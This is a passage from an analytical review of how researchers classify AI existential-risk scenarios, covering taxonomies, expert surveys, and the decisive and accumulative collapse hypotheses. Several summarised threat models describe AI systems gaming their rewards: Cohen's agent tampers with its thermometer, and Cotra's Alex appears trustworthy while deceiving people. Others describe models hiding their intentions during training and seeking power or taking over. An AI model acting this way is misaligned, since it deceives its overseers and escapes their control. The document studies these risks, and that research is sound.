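One axis of the review is the technical cause, which can be specification gaming, goal misgeneralization or both. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) defines specification gaming as a system learning the goal its designers specified, when that goal differs from what they intended in ways they did not foresee. It defines goal misgeneralization as a system learning a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but departs from it after deployment.

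Suppose a company trains a research model by having reviewers reward impressive findings. If the model invents data during training and the reviewers reward it, that is specification gaming. If the reviewers catch every invention, the model may learn to satisfy reviewers rather than to be honest. It would then behave well until it worked without reviewers, when it would invent data, which is goal misgeneralization.

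The DeepMind team distinguished specification gaming from goal misgeneralization by the feedback given in training. Feedback is good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose, and any bad feedback makes the case specification gaming. The system's reasons don't matter, so a model that behaves perfectly in training only to hide its intentions has received good feedback, and its later misbehaviour counts as goal misgeneralization. The team acknowledges that, awkwardly, one bad reward among a huge number is enough to make a case specification gaming, even if it made no difference to the outcome.

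The other axis is the path to catastrophe. On one path, a misaligned system seeks power because power gives it more ways to achieve its goal. On the other, catastrophe comes from complicated interactions between systems that people depend on and can't easily stop or replace. Having several AI systems doesn't by itself put a scenario on the second path, because the team expects several in every realistic case.

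Four of the arguments show how the axes work:

- **Cohen and colleagues** consider an agent whose reward depends on the temperature of a room. The agent sees only the thermometer reading, so it can experiment to find out whether the room or the reading determines its reward. Once it learns that the reading does, it tampers with the thermometer and then gathers resources to protect its control. This is specification gaming that leads to power-seeking.
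- **Ajeya Cotra** imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on many tasks using human feedback. Alex understands how its training works and earns more reward by appearing trustworthy than by being so. It may end up wanting reward or something else, but power helps in either case, so the team records both technical causes.
- **Nate Soares** expects a sudden advance in capabilities to defeat the methods that kept weaker systems under control. The team codes this as goal misgeneralization that leads to power-seeking, though it finds the technical cause somewhat ambiguous.
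- **WFLL 1**, in which society gradually hands control to systems with measurable targets, combines specification gaming with the interaction of many systems.

| Path to catastrophe | Specification gaming | Both causes | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| One misaligned power-seeking system | Cohen and colleagues | Five arguments, including Cotra's and WFLL 2 | Two arguments, including Soares's |
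| Interaction of many systems | WFLL 1 and "Production Web" | ? | ? |

The team added the question marks to show potential gaps in the literature, and says it would be interesting to see threat models that fill them.

One of these gaps may result from the coding. Clarke and Martin classify WFLL 2 as multipolar, and its final collapse is a chain of failures among systems that people can no longer do without. The DeepMind team reasonably puts WFLL 2 on the power-seeking path because its systems learn to seek influence, but the story also fits the other path. Coding it under both paths would fill the cell for both causes without a new story. The cell for goal misgeneralization alone would remain empty.

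### What the axes assume

The team also considered which threat model would most likely explain an existential catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Its answer was close to Cotra's argument, with a system that deliberately deceives people to gain power. This threat model belongs in the fullest cell.

One commenter on the review objected that this adds unnecessary assumptions. Training on human approval already rewards outputs that mislead the people judging them, so a system could acquire deceptive habits without planning to deceive anyone or seeking power. The commenter argued that the plainest examples of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization lead to something like WFLL 1, and that a story that needs fewer assumptions should get more probability.

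A member of the team replied, speaking personally, that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which is not useful. They thought a detail was worth adding if it covered much of the probability and suggested a remedy, and that deliberate deception did both. They put the odds that a catastrophe would involve explicit deception at perhaps 20 to 1, or about 95%. It suggests a remedy because researchers could look for a system's knowledge that it is doing something its designers did not intend.

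Another participant doubted that deception without ambition could cause a catastrophe, since a chatbot might mislead all its users without doing anything worse. The commenter answered that companies will let AI run much of the economy because it is profitable, and that deceptive habits are then dangerous enough to cause one. This persuaded the participant that specification gaming alone could be enough under the wrong social conditions. The axes don't cover those conditions, so a coder who uses them should add a variable for how much society depends on AI systems. This would also make WFLL 1 easier to distinguish from a story about a dishonest chatbot.

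A separate objection to the definition of specification gaming is that perhaps no feedback is good in every possible situation, because people judge a system through observations and a sufficiently capable system can fake them. Whether feedback counts as good would then depend on how capable the system is. If coders applied the definition this strictly, they would find specification gaming in almost every story, and the variable would do little to distinguish one story from another. A more practical rule is to code specification gaming only when the text describes bad feedback that affects the plot.

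The review also leaves out threat models in which the main problem is people's poor decisions about how to use AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) starts from a wider classification with four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The 2022 axes are best treated as a subdivision of misalignment, because a coder who applied them to a whole collection of scenarios could only code a terrorist's virus as "other".

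### From two axes to fifty columns

An intern at EffiSciences, a French non-profit, found that the DeepMind classification didn't distinguish technical causes finely enough. The result was *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, a table of threat models for researchers who want to test a proposed safety measure. They find the threat model that the measure might prevent, see which of its features the measure would change, and judge how much that would help. A longer accompanying spreadsheet codes many of the same threat models in roughly fifty columns.

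| Group of variables | What the spreadsheet records |
|---|---|
| Type of misalignment | Whether the fault lies in the developers' intentions, the goal they give the system, or the goal it learns |
| Technical causes | Specification gaming, and several ways a system can come to hold the wrong goal |
| Social causes | Bad actors, competitive pressure and other failures of coordination |
| Capabilities | Planning, self-awareness, ease of copying, and whether a system seizes power or receives it |
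| Severity | Extreme suffering, extinction, disempowerment or lost potential, and whether recovery is possible |
| Timing | When the danger arrives, how fast capabilities rise, and whether there are warnings |
| Relations between systems | How similar the systems are, and whether they cooperate or compete |

The social causes are the most useful addition. Competitive pressure was the most frequently cited factor in the threat models, a finding that a scheme with only technical causes could not have produced. The intern had expected technical difficulty to matter most, and the result changed their mind about the importance of coordination.

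Much of the spreadsheet is empty. It lists eight threat models, but the row for Soares's argument has no codes. The other seven rows have about 150 codes in total, which leaves more than half of their cells without one. A dash means that the text does not provide the information, while a blank means that the compiler had not found it or had not yet looked for it. Only about 20 cells have a dash, so the spreadsheet shows that filling in fifty variables is a lot of work, but it is much weaker evidence of what short texts leave out. The simpler public table uses a question mark for both cases, so its readers can't tell which one applies.

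The length of a text doesn't predict how many codes it gets. WFLL 1 is half of a blog post and has about 26, while Joseph Carlsmith's detailed report on power-seeking AI has about 25. Evan Hubinger's argument that training is likely to produce deceptive models has the fewest, about 14, because it concentrates on one mechanism inside the training process, and much of what happens in the world afterwards is irrelevant to it. Coders can expect few codes for other threat models that focus on a single mechanism, however carefully argued.

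Many of the codes, such as "necessary", "unnecessary" and "irrelevant", record whether a feature is necessary to the argument, not whether it occurs. This is a good way to code arguments, because an argument that a catastrophe would happen with or without long-term planning by the AI system covers both values of that variable, whereas a story normally shows only one. But the spreadsheet also contains "yes", "very yes" and "aye", so anyone counting cells would first have to reduce the codes to a fixed list.

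The intern also disagreed with the DeepMind review about individual cases, and thought that Cohen and colleagues' argument was closer to goal misgeneralization than to specification gaming. Moving that argument would create a new gap, because it is the only one in its cell of the DeepMind grid. A member of the DeepMind team later had similar difficulty classifying another argument by Soares, that deceptiveness is hard to separate from general capability. They thought it probably belonged under specification gaming but could also be goal misgeneralization. With two coders and ten texts, a single disagreement can change which futures appear to be missing.

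Adding variables also multiplies the cells. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses seven variables (intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity, reach and order) to characterise six catastrophic risks. With only two values each, they would make 2⁷ = 128 cells, so six risks with one cell each would leave at least 122 empty. Twelve variables with four values each make 4¹², or almost 17 million cells. Nobody can read through that many empty cells, so a long list of variables is more useful for describing each story than for building a grid of every combination.

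### A survey as a test of coverage

Coders can also test a set of categories by asking experts how likely a scenario is to fall outside it. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios and of "other scenarios". They sent the survey in August 2020 to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, most of them at leading research organisations, and 75 (56%) replied.

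| Category | Definition in the survey | Explicit exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | None |
| WFLL 2 | Many systems learn to seek influence and later fail catastrophically | None |
| WFLL 1 | Systems pursue measurable goals, and people permanently lose some influence | Cases that also involve superintelligence or WFLL 2 |
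| War | People deliberately fight a catastrophic war that would not have been catastrophic without AI | None |
| Misuse | Someone intentionally misuses AI | Wars that would not have happened without AI |

The five scenarios each had a mean between 15% and 18% and a median between 10% and 12.5%. "Other scenarios" had a mean of 25% and a median of 20%. The researchers could skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour, so the means come from slightly different groups and need not add up to exactly 100%.

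Clarke, Carlier and Schuett chose the five most prominent scenarios in the field, but specialists gave the residual category more probability than any one of them, so the set clearly fails the test of coverage. Some specialists described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. Such responses are better evidence of a gap than an empty cell in a taxonomy, because someone who knows the subject has already judged the missing scenario possible and relevant.

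The survey also indicates how much a taxonomy limited to AI takeover leaves out. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to superintelligence and the two WFLL scenarios, in which misaligned AI systems take control of the future. The mean estimates for war and misuse total 30% to 36%, about twice the figure for superintelligence, although superintelligence had received far more scrutiny than the other scenarios.

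The similar means do not reflect agreement. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett measured the spread by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean. If respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different answer, the deviation for each scenario would have been

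(1/6) × (5/6) + (5/6) × (1/6) ≈ 28 percentage points.

The actual deviations were between 9 and 18 points, roughly a third to two-thirds of what complete polarisation would produce. Scott Alexander described the paper in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* before the full version was public. He reports that people tended slightly to worry most about scenarios from their own field. Those in policy gave more weight to war and misuse, and those in technical work gave more weight to failures of optimisation.

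Respondents found WFLL 1, which doesn't require a system that plots against people, about as likely as WFLL 2. This is hard to reconcile with the 20 to 1 odds in the argument about deception, though the comparison is loose because the survey counted even a partial loss of influence under WFLL 1.

### Where the survey's categories overlap

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett acknowledge several limitations, especially that the scenarios can overlap despite the exclusions in their definitions. Suppose an influence-seeking AI system persuades a government to start a nuclear war, which leaves the system in control. This fits the definition of war, because people deliberately use the weapons, and perhaps that of WFLL 2 as well. One respondent might divide the probability between the two scenarios, while another might assign it all to the cause they considered more important.

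Other stories fit only under "other scenarios". "Flash War" begins with a malfunction, so its automatic version is not a war that people wage deliberately. "Soft takeoff" ends with one system in control, but that system doesn't pull ahead quickly enough to meet the definition of superintelligence.

The residual category is wider still because the survey counts any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One commenter pointed out that this covers a nuclear war in 2050 in a world that never built AGI, if an aligned AGI would have prevented the war. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett intended to include such cases but accepted that respondents might not have realised this. Another commenter objected to combining catastrophes from too much AI and from too little in one question, since they call for opposite remedies. A scenario coder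 should separate the two, and a variable for whether AGI is ever built would be enough to do so.

Clarke (2022), in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, later suggested a broader classification, which gives names to several futures that the five scenarios omit or barely cover:

- **Value erosion:** competition shapes the future so strongly that people are powerless, even though they never explicitly lose control to AI systems.
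- **A "lame" future:** people use AI to lock in values or institutions that turn out to be mediocre.
- **Degraded reasoning:** persuasion tools and personalised media make it harder for society to reach sound decisions, which raises other risks.
- **Conflict between AI systems:** powerful systems make threats against one another, for example to create digital people who suffer.

A lame future can come about without a malfunction, villain or war, and it has no technical cause in DeepMind's sense. The people living in it may be content. Clarke calls the classification a quick attempt and agrees with a commenter that some of its boundaries are fuzzy, particularly the one between a source of catastrophe and a factor that makes catastrophe more likely. Sources and factors should be coded as separate variables, because a single story can include both.

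### Why the percentages are historical

The survey records what one group of researchers thought in August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Opinions were also changing, with 69% saying they had lowered their estimate for superintelligence since their first year in the field, and most of the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years. The percentages are therefore unsuitable as current probabilities, or as weights for deciding which gaps matter most. The finding that the best-known categories left out a great deal is more durable.

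Later surveys used different questions, so their results can't update the shares. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserve. More than half considered substantial or extreme concern appropriate for six of them, including false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. The scenarios can overlap because respondents don't have to divide 100% between them, but the ratings don't show how much the list leaves out. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey covered extinction without specifying a mechanism. Katja Grace, who led the research, replies that it is important to know whether researchers consider existential risk a concern. Both have a point, but testing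 a taxonomy of mechanisms requires a question that names them.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) investigates why experts disagree, not the relative likelihood of different catastrophes. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports what worries AI researchers most. Only 3% named an existential threat, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. Because these figures cover only researchers' greatest worries, some of those who gave other answers may also consider an existential catastrophe possible. The ranking also depends on the categories. Another coder might merge malicious use and misuse because they are so similar. If each researcher gave one answer, the combined category would have 21%, more than twice the share for misinformation.

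## Coding catastrophes as decisive or accumulative

RAI UK counted an existential threat, misinformation and job losses as separate worries. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that they may be connected, because harms of the familiar kind could build up until they cause an existential catastrophe. She contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could bring one about:

- **Decisive:** an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently reduces what humanity can achieve.
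- **Accumulative:** smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as evidence that the decisive view is the conventional one. Ord wrote that any such catastrophe has to be "the decisive moment of human history", and he excludes combinations of events that are merely bad in sum. His statement implies that there is a point at which humanity fails, but it implies little about how long humanity takes to get there. In a 2019 talk, Ord counts extinction, a ruined world that can never rebuild civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that never ends as existential catastrophes. Such a regime could take decades to establish itself.

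### How small faults could lead to collapse

Kasirzadeh compares the two hypotheses using systems analysis, which researchers also use to study financial shocks and tipping points in the climate. It follows a disturbance through four stages:

1. **Perturbation:** something goes wrong in one place, such as a software bug in an AI model.
2. **Propagation:** the effects spread through a network, as when one trading error sets off automated responses from other programs.
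3. **Compounding or cascading:** the effects grow, either because other systems build on the faulty output or because the disturbance returns to its source and strengthens it.
4. **Transition:** the whole system passes a threshold and changes abruptly, like glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

Kasirzadeh applies this to three connected parts of society. In the economy, automation changes which jobs exist, and the gains go mostly to people who can already afford to adapt, which widens inequality further. In politics, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. In the military, national security strategies shape which AI technologies countries develop, and those technologies then change relations between countries. She doesn't claim the list is complete.

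### The "perfect storm MISTER" scenario

Her main illustration is a story set in 2040 called MISTER, which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and combine them into networks that can attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous pathogens. People censor themselves because they assume that someone is watching.

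Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for an adequate basic income, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Trade has split into a US-led bloc and a Chinese one.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack disables power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Several of the earlier harms make the blackout much worse than it would otherwise have been:

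| Earlier harm | Contribution to the collapse |
|---|---|
| Insecure devices and increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks | Make the attack on the grids possible |
| AI-driven manipulation of financial markets | Leaves markets too unstable to survive the blackout |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | Turn existing divisions into unrest and hinder attempts to restore order |
| Minor errors in AI systems | Become failures in health care and communications |

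Other harms have no clear role in the ending. Nobody releases the engineered pathogens, and Kasirzadeh lists rights infringement among the causes of the collapse without explaining what it contributes. She also leaves the outcome slightly open by describing recovery as extremely difficult and irreversible collapse as a real possibility. A strict coder would therefore record "catastrophe, permanence uncertain", even though she wrote the story to illustrate a permanent catastrophe.

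### The two pathways compared

Kasirzadeh illustrates the decisive pathway with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system's only goal is to make paperclips. The system acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring factories and energy, and it may eliminate humans because they could switch it off. Nothing slows it down in the way that starvation slows predators that eat too much of their prey.

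| | Decisive pathway | Accumulative pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local problems |
| Spread | Quickly, to every important part of society | Through particular clusters of institutions |
| Development | Immediate acceleration in one direction | Disruptions interact and gradually reduce society's ability to correct itself |

The accumulative pathway isn't a steady decline. Kasirzadeh's diagram of it zigzags to allow for partial recoveries, although society becomes more fragile overall.

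For decisive risks, she recommends central control of advanced AI development, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, and for accumulative risks, many regulators who monitor their own sectors and share what they find. A collection of scenarios with only one kind of catastrophe could therefore leave its readers unprepared for the other.

### A rule for triggers

Both pathways can end suddenly, so a coder has to decide whether the trigger or the build-up determines the code. Published examples differ on this. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the spread of nuclear weapons, because each additional weapon slightly increases the danger. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses nuclear war as an example of a decisive risk and financial crises as the model of accumulative risk. Banks can lend one another money when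 they run short, so the system withstands shocks for years while its reserves shrink, until one shock brings it down.

A counterfactual rule would make the coding more consistent. The coder imagines the event that starts the final collapse, with the same AI systems behind it, striking society as it was at the beginning of the story. The scenario is decisive if the result would still be a permanent catastrophe, and accumulative if society would probably recover.

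The rule works well for the two main examples. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would defeat a healthy society as well as a fragile one, so that story is decisive. If the MISTER cyberattack hit the world of the early 2020s, it would do terrible damage, but people would probably restore power and rebuild, so MISTER is accumulative. WFLL 2 is also accumulative under the rule, because the war or natural disaster that starts the final collapse would be less dangerous if people had not automated so much.

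Under this rule, the coder still has to choose which event is the trigger, and that choice can change how a story is coded. A nuclear war that starts with a false alarm is accumulative if the alarm is the trigger, because the alarm would be harmless in a world without missiles, but decisive if the trigger is the launch of thousands of missiles. Coders should therefore write down which event they treated as the trigger.

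*AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replies to Vredenburgh with a case that is harder to code. AI systems slowly accumulate power and only then destroy humanity, all at once. Cappelen and colleagues call this accumulative because the power builds up slowly. On Vredenburgh's account, decisive risks come from agents who act intentionally and have centralised control over the means of destruction, which is a reason to call the case decisive. Under the counterfactual rule, the code depends on how the systems became powerful. If they secretly built better weapons, they could have defeated the original society too, so the story is decisive. If people gradually put them in charge of power stations and the police, it is accumulative.

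The rule can't classify WFLL 1, because nothing triggers a final collapse. *What failure looks like* warns that there may be no discrete point at which people agree things have gone wrong. But in the comments, Christiano says that WFLL 1 describes the last moments when people could have avoided disaster, and that this period could look quite brief to an onlooker. He expects a robot takeover soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year. Coders should therefore record separately whether a last chance exists and whether anyone in the story recognises it.

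### Four questions in one label

These cases are hard to code because "decisive or accumulative" combines at least four questions: how fast the catastrophe develops, how many causes it has, whether an AI agent intends the outcome, and whether there is an identifiable last moment to prevent it. The table gives the answers for six stories.

| Story | Speed | Causes | Does an AI agent intend it? | Last moment |
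|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | Fast | One system | Yes, as a means to its goal | Before the system gains control |
| "Flash War" (automatic version) | Fast | One malfunction and two rival systems | No | Before the malfunction |
| "Soft takeoff" | Slow | One system overtakes many | Yes | Before it outgrows its rivals |
| WFLL 2 | Slow, then fast | Many systems and a crisis | Yes | Before the crisis |
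| MISTER | Slow, then fast | Many | Not stated, as the attacker is unknown | Unclear |
| WFLL 1 | Slow | Many | No | None that people recognise |

Even if each of the four questions had only two possible answers, there would be 16 cells. The typical decisive story occupies one, and its exact opposite occupies another. The label gives a coder little guidance about the other 14, which contain well-known stories such as "Soft takeoff".

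Researchers also differ on whether the labels "decisive" and "accumulative" depend on intent. An accidental "Flash War" would be decisive under Kasirzadeh's definition, which doesn't mention intent, but not under Vredenburgh's description, which requires intentional action. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* codes accumulative loss of control as unintentional, which would exclude WFLL 2 even though its disruptions accumulate.

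Vredenburgh points out that a decisive risk can be cumulative, because each decision to deploy a slightly more advanced system may add only a little to the probability of extinction. The probability then builds up over many decisions, while the harm arrives all at once. In MISTER, the harm itself builds up. When counting causes, a coder should therefore count the harms that contribute to the catastrophe separately from the decisions that made it more likely.

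### A catastrophe without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that fits neither hypothesis. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) pays for labour, and consumer spending, much of it from wages, equals about 70% of GDP. States need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and carry out orders. Even harmful ideologies need living people to spread them, which has limited the damage they can do.

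AI could remove this dependence without any sudden advance. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to those that don't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Once most tax revenue comes from AI, governments have less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their people because they hardly need to tax them.

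Attempts to correct one part of society can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. People can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them. If citizens then demand more control over the state, their votes may reflect a culture that AI systems increasingly produce. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that the economy, culture and the state will keep one another in check.

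Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Either can happen without AI systems coordinating a bid for power, even if each system does exactly what its owner asks.

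The story resembles an accumulative catastrophe because it is gradual, has many causes and needs no hostile agent, but Kasirzadeh's definition also requires society to lose resilience and then collapse. In this story, institutions keep working but no longer need people or answer to them. The economy can grow throughout, crime can fall, and public services can improve. An automated security service might even make the state harder to overthrow.

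Coders therefore need a third value, such as "drift", for a permanent loss of human influence without a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues cite an earlier version of this idea, the slow "whimper" in Nick Bostrom's 2002 taxonomy of existential risks, in which evolution erodes humanity's potential or core values. Without a separate value, drift is easy to confuse with collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* defines accumulative risk as ending in a critical event, but its example is gradual disempowerment, in which people who have lost their jobs to AI can no longer afford to live.

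The last moment in this story should be coded "Not stated" instead of "None". Kulveit and colleagues say the thresholds beyond which people lose too much influence are an open research question, so they don't rule out a point of no return. A coder also has to decide when the catastrophe has happened. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment that leaves living standards no worse than today's an enormous loss of human potential. Someone who judges a future mainly by how well people live might not call it a catastrophe. Coding people's influence and their living standards as separate variables lets people with either view use the same data.

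### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He points out that technological change has often provoked organised resistance, such as the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and a strike by Hollywood writers. Workers whose jobs are at risk today are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička imagines politics dividing between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. The anticipation of very powerful AI could then disrupt society before the technology arrives, which he calls a social singularity.

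Citizens resist surveillance in Kasirzadeh's political example and riot in MISTER, so the claim that these accounts lack opposition is too strong. However, their resistance only makes matters worse, which supports Jedlička's more precise criticism that the feedback in both accounts always reinforces the danger. Kulveit and colleagues also consider protest, but argue that a government with advanced AI may be able to predict unrest and stop it before it has much effect.

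There is some historical evidence for both sides. Cappelen and colleagues, discussing a different proposal to use unrest over automation to win a ban on AI development, know of no good example of such unrest permanently stopping automation in an entire field. But they mention that New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law inspired partly by worries about automation. This suggests that people can preserve some jobs, but such a small exception is weak evidence that they could stop a change across the whole economy.

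Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently and will probably adopt it at different speeds. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. Differences between countries would then delay the outcome but not prevent it, unless the cautious countries could defend themselves or persuade the others to join them.

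A scenario coder can use this disagreement without settling it. One variable should record whether people resist, and another whether their resistance reduces the harm, increases it or has no effect. Neither MISTER nor *Gradual Disempowerment* contains successful resistance, so a collection of similar stories would have an obvious gap there.

### Can a gradual collapse be permanent?

The first of two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it doesn't show that the collapse would last. The survivors of MISTER would still have books, tools and farmland, and she doesn't explain why their descendants could never rebuild.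 WFLL 2 is clearer about what prevents recovery, because powerful AI systems remain after the collapse and people can't get rid of them. Coders should record what prevents recovery, or "Not stated" if the author gives no reason.

The second objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions well enough for the hypothesis to be useful. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and that regulators can look for early warning signs. She accepts that the monitoring methods still need considerable development, and she proposes testing the hypothesis with computer simulations. Vredenburgh suggests adapting the stress tests that central banks use to estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Researchers could develop similar tests for social systems that depend on AI. Waiting for an accident to alert the public would be less reliable, because a weakening system may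 absorb every shock until it is close to collapse.

### Present harms and extinction

Kasirzadeh also claims that the accumulative hypothesis can reconcile people who worry about present harms with people who worry about extinction. The two groups have often treated their concerns as separate. She cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, distinguished his concerns from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider existentially serious. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) counts Gebru among the scholars who have criticised the existential risk narrative, particularly in the popular media. If disinformation and insecure software can contribute to a collapse, both groups have a reason to reduce them.

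This gives the two groups some shared work, but it doesn't settle which harms should come first. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications. A hiring program that discriminates against disabled applicants wrongs them even if it never threatens civilisation, and a policy that ranked harms by their contribution to extinction might neglect it. She also attributes part of the division to different values, including disagreement over longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a major priority. Evidence that harms accumulate can't resolve that disagreement.

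A scenario can test the more limited claim that present harms could contribute to a catastrophe, if it explains how. For each present harm, a coder can ask whether removing it from the story would change the ending. In MISTER, removing the disinformation would make it easier to restore order after the blackout, but removing the engineered pathogens would change nothing.

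## Coding futures that may not end in catastrophe

Schemes that sort causes, responsibility, takeovers or collapses all begin with something going wrong, so coders need other variables to describe futures in which AI progress stalls or powerful AI leaves most people better off. Some of these variables come from studies of the conditions under which advanced AI might arrive, and others from philosophical work on how humanity could survive it.

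### Fourteen conditions for advanced AI

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) describe the arrival of advanced AI with 14 variables. The three worked at the US National Intelligence University and wanted a template for alternative futures, so only two of the variables specify the main danger. The rest concern the technology, the people who develop it and the institutions that govern it.

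Experts rated how likely each value was and how much impact it would have on society and security. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, with likelihood before the slash and impact after it.

| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Capability | Low 27/41; moderate 62/47; ecology of many interacting systems 66/32; AGI 51/74 |
| Speed | Slow 33/20; moderate and uncontrolled 55/60; moderate and competitive 55/50; fast 45/88 |
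| Diffusion | Decentralised 49/40; multipolar 66/56; centralised 38/75 |
| Arrival | Under 20 years 42/78; 20–40 years 66/59; over 40 years 43/34 |
| Accelerant | Better use of existing chips 56/71; new insight 71/30; robot bodies or new data 54/47 |
| Paradigm | Current methods 50/76; new methods 60/34; hybrid 72/42 |
| Race dynamics | Cooperation 37/13; isolation 49/60; monopolisation 63/71; arms race 67/86 |
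| Main class of risk | Misuse 62/71; failures 74/68; structural 61/58 |
| Main technical danger | Goal alignment 74/70; power-seeking 65/84; inner alignment 57/56 |
| Safety techniques | Current ones still work 42/34; new ones needed 69/55; different ones for each system 53/76 |
| Developer | Coalition of states 38/15; one country 60/39; company or research institution 70/77; individual 31/56 |
| Region | US and Western Europe 78/20; Asia-Pacific 54/66; Africa or Latin America 27/53 |
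| International governance | Weak 44/73; moderate 49/34; strong 43/15 |
| Company coordination on safety | Decreases 39/79; increases 54/29; common standards 49/12 |

Diffusion describes who has the technology. The technology is decentralised if anyone can download it, multipolar if leading companies in several countries have it, and centralised if only one laboratory or government programme has it. A fast transition takes minutes to days, and a moderate one months or years, but less than a decade.

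Kilian and colleagues received 79 completed surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. They approached AI companies (including DeepMind and OpenAI), universities, risk analysts in defence and intelligence, and people on alignment forums. Participants judged their own expertise, and the ratings of those with only basic knowledge varied most. Many experts found impact hard to judge, which may explain why fewer impact surveys were completed.

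Participants rated the likelihood of each value separately, so the ratings are not probabilities divided among the values. The three ratings for arrival, for example, add up to 151. The 66 for "20–40 years" means that participants found this range more plausible than the others, not that they gave it a 66% chance.

A different problem with the impact scale is that participants evidently thought mainly of harm. The question did not specify whether the impact should be good or bad, but they gave an arms race 86 and cooperation 13. A treaty that spread the benefits of AI around the world would presumably have a large impact in the ordinary sense, yet it would probably score low on this scale.

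A coder can ignore the ratings and keep the variables, but some of the definitions need repair. Kilian and colleagues define "under 20 years" as before 2040 and "20–40 years" as between 2035 and 2070, so a story in which advanced AI arrives in 2037 fits both. They define "low" capability as AI staying roughly as capable as "current" systems, meaning those of 2022. Sarma and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents could complete on their own doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so a scenario in which progress stops in 2026 would not count as "low" if the coder applied the definition literally. Using calendar years that don't overlap and tying capability levels to particular tasks would fix both problems.

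### Four futures out of fifteen million

Choosing one value for each variable gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. (The study reports 47 values but lists 46, and its calculation uses 46.) To reduce this number, Kilian and colleagues used a version of general morphological analysis, a method that sets out the values of many variables and examines them in pairs. They averaged the two likelihoods and the two impacts for each pair of values. For example, AGI with a moderate, competitive transition scores 53 for likelihood and 62 for impact. An algorithm then grouped pairs with similar scores into four clusters, and the team wrote a future for each.

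| Future | Arrival | Speed and diffusion | Race dynamics | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Over 40 years | Slow, decentralised | Isolation | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
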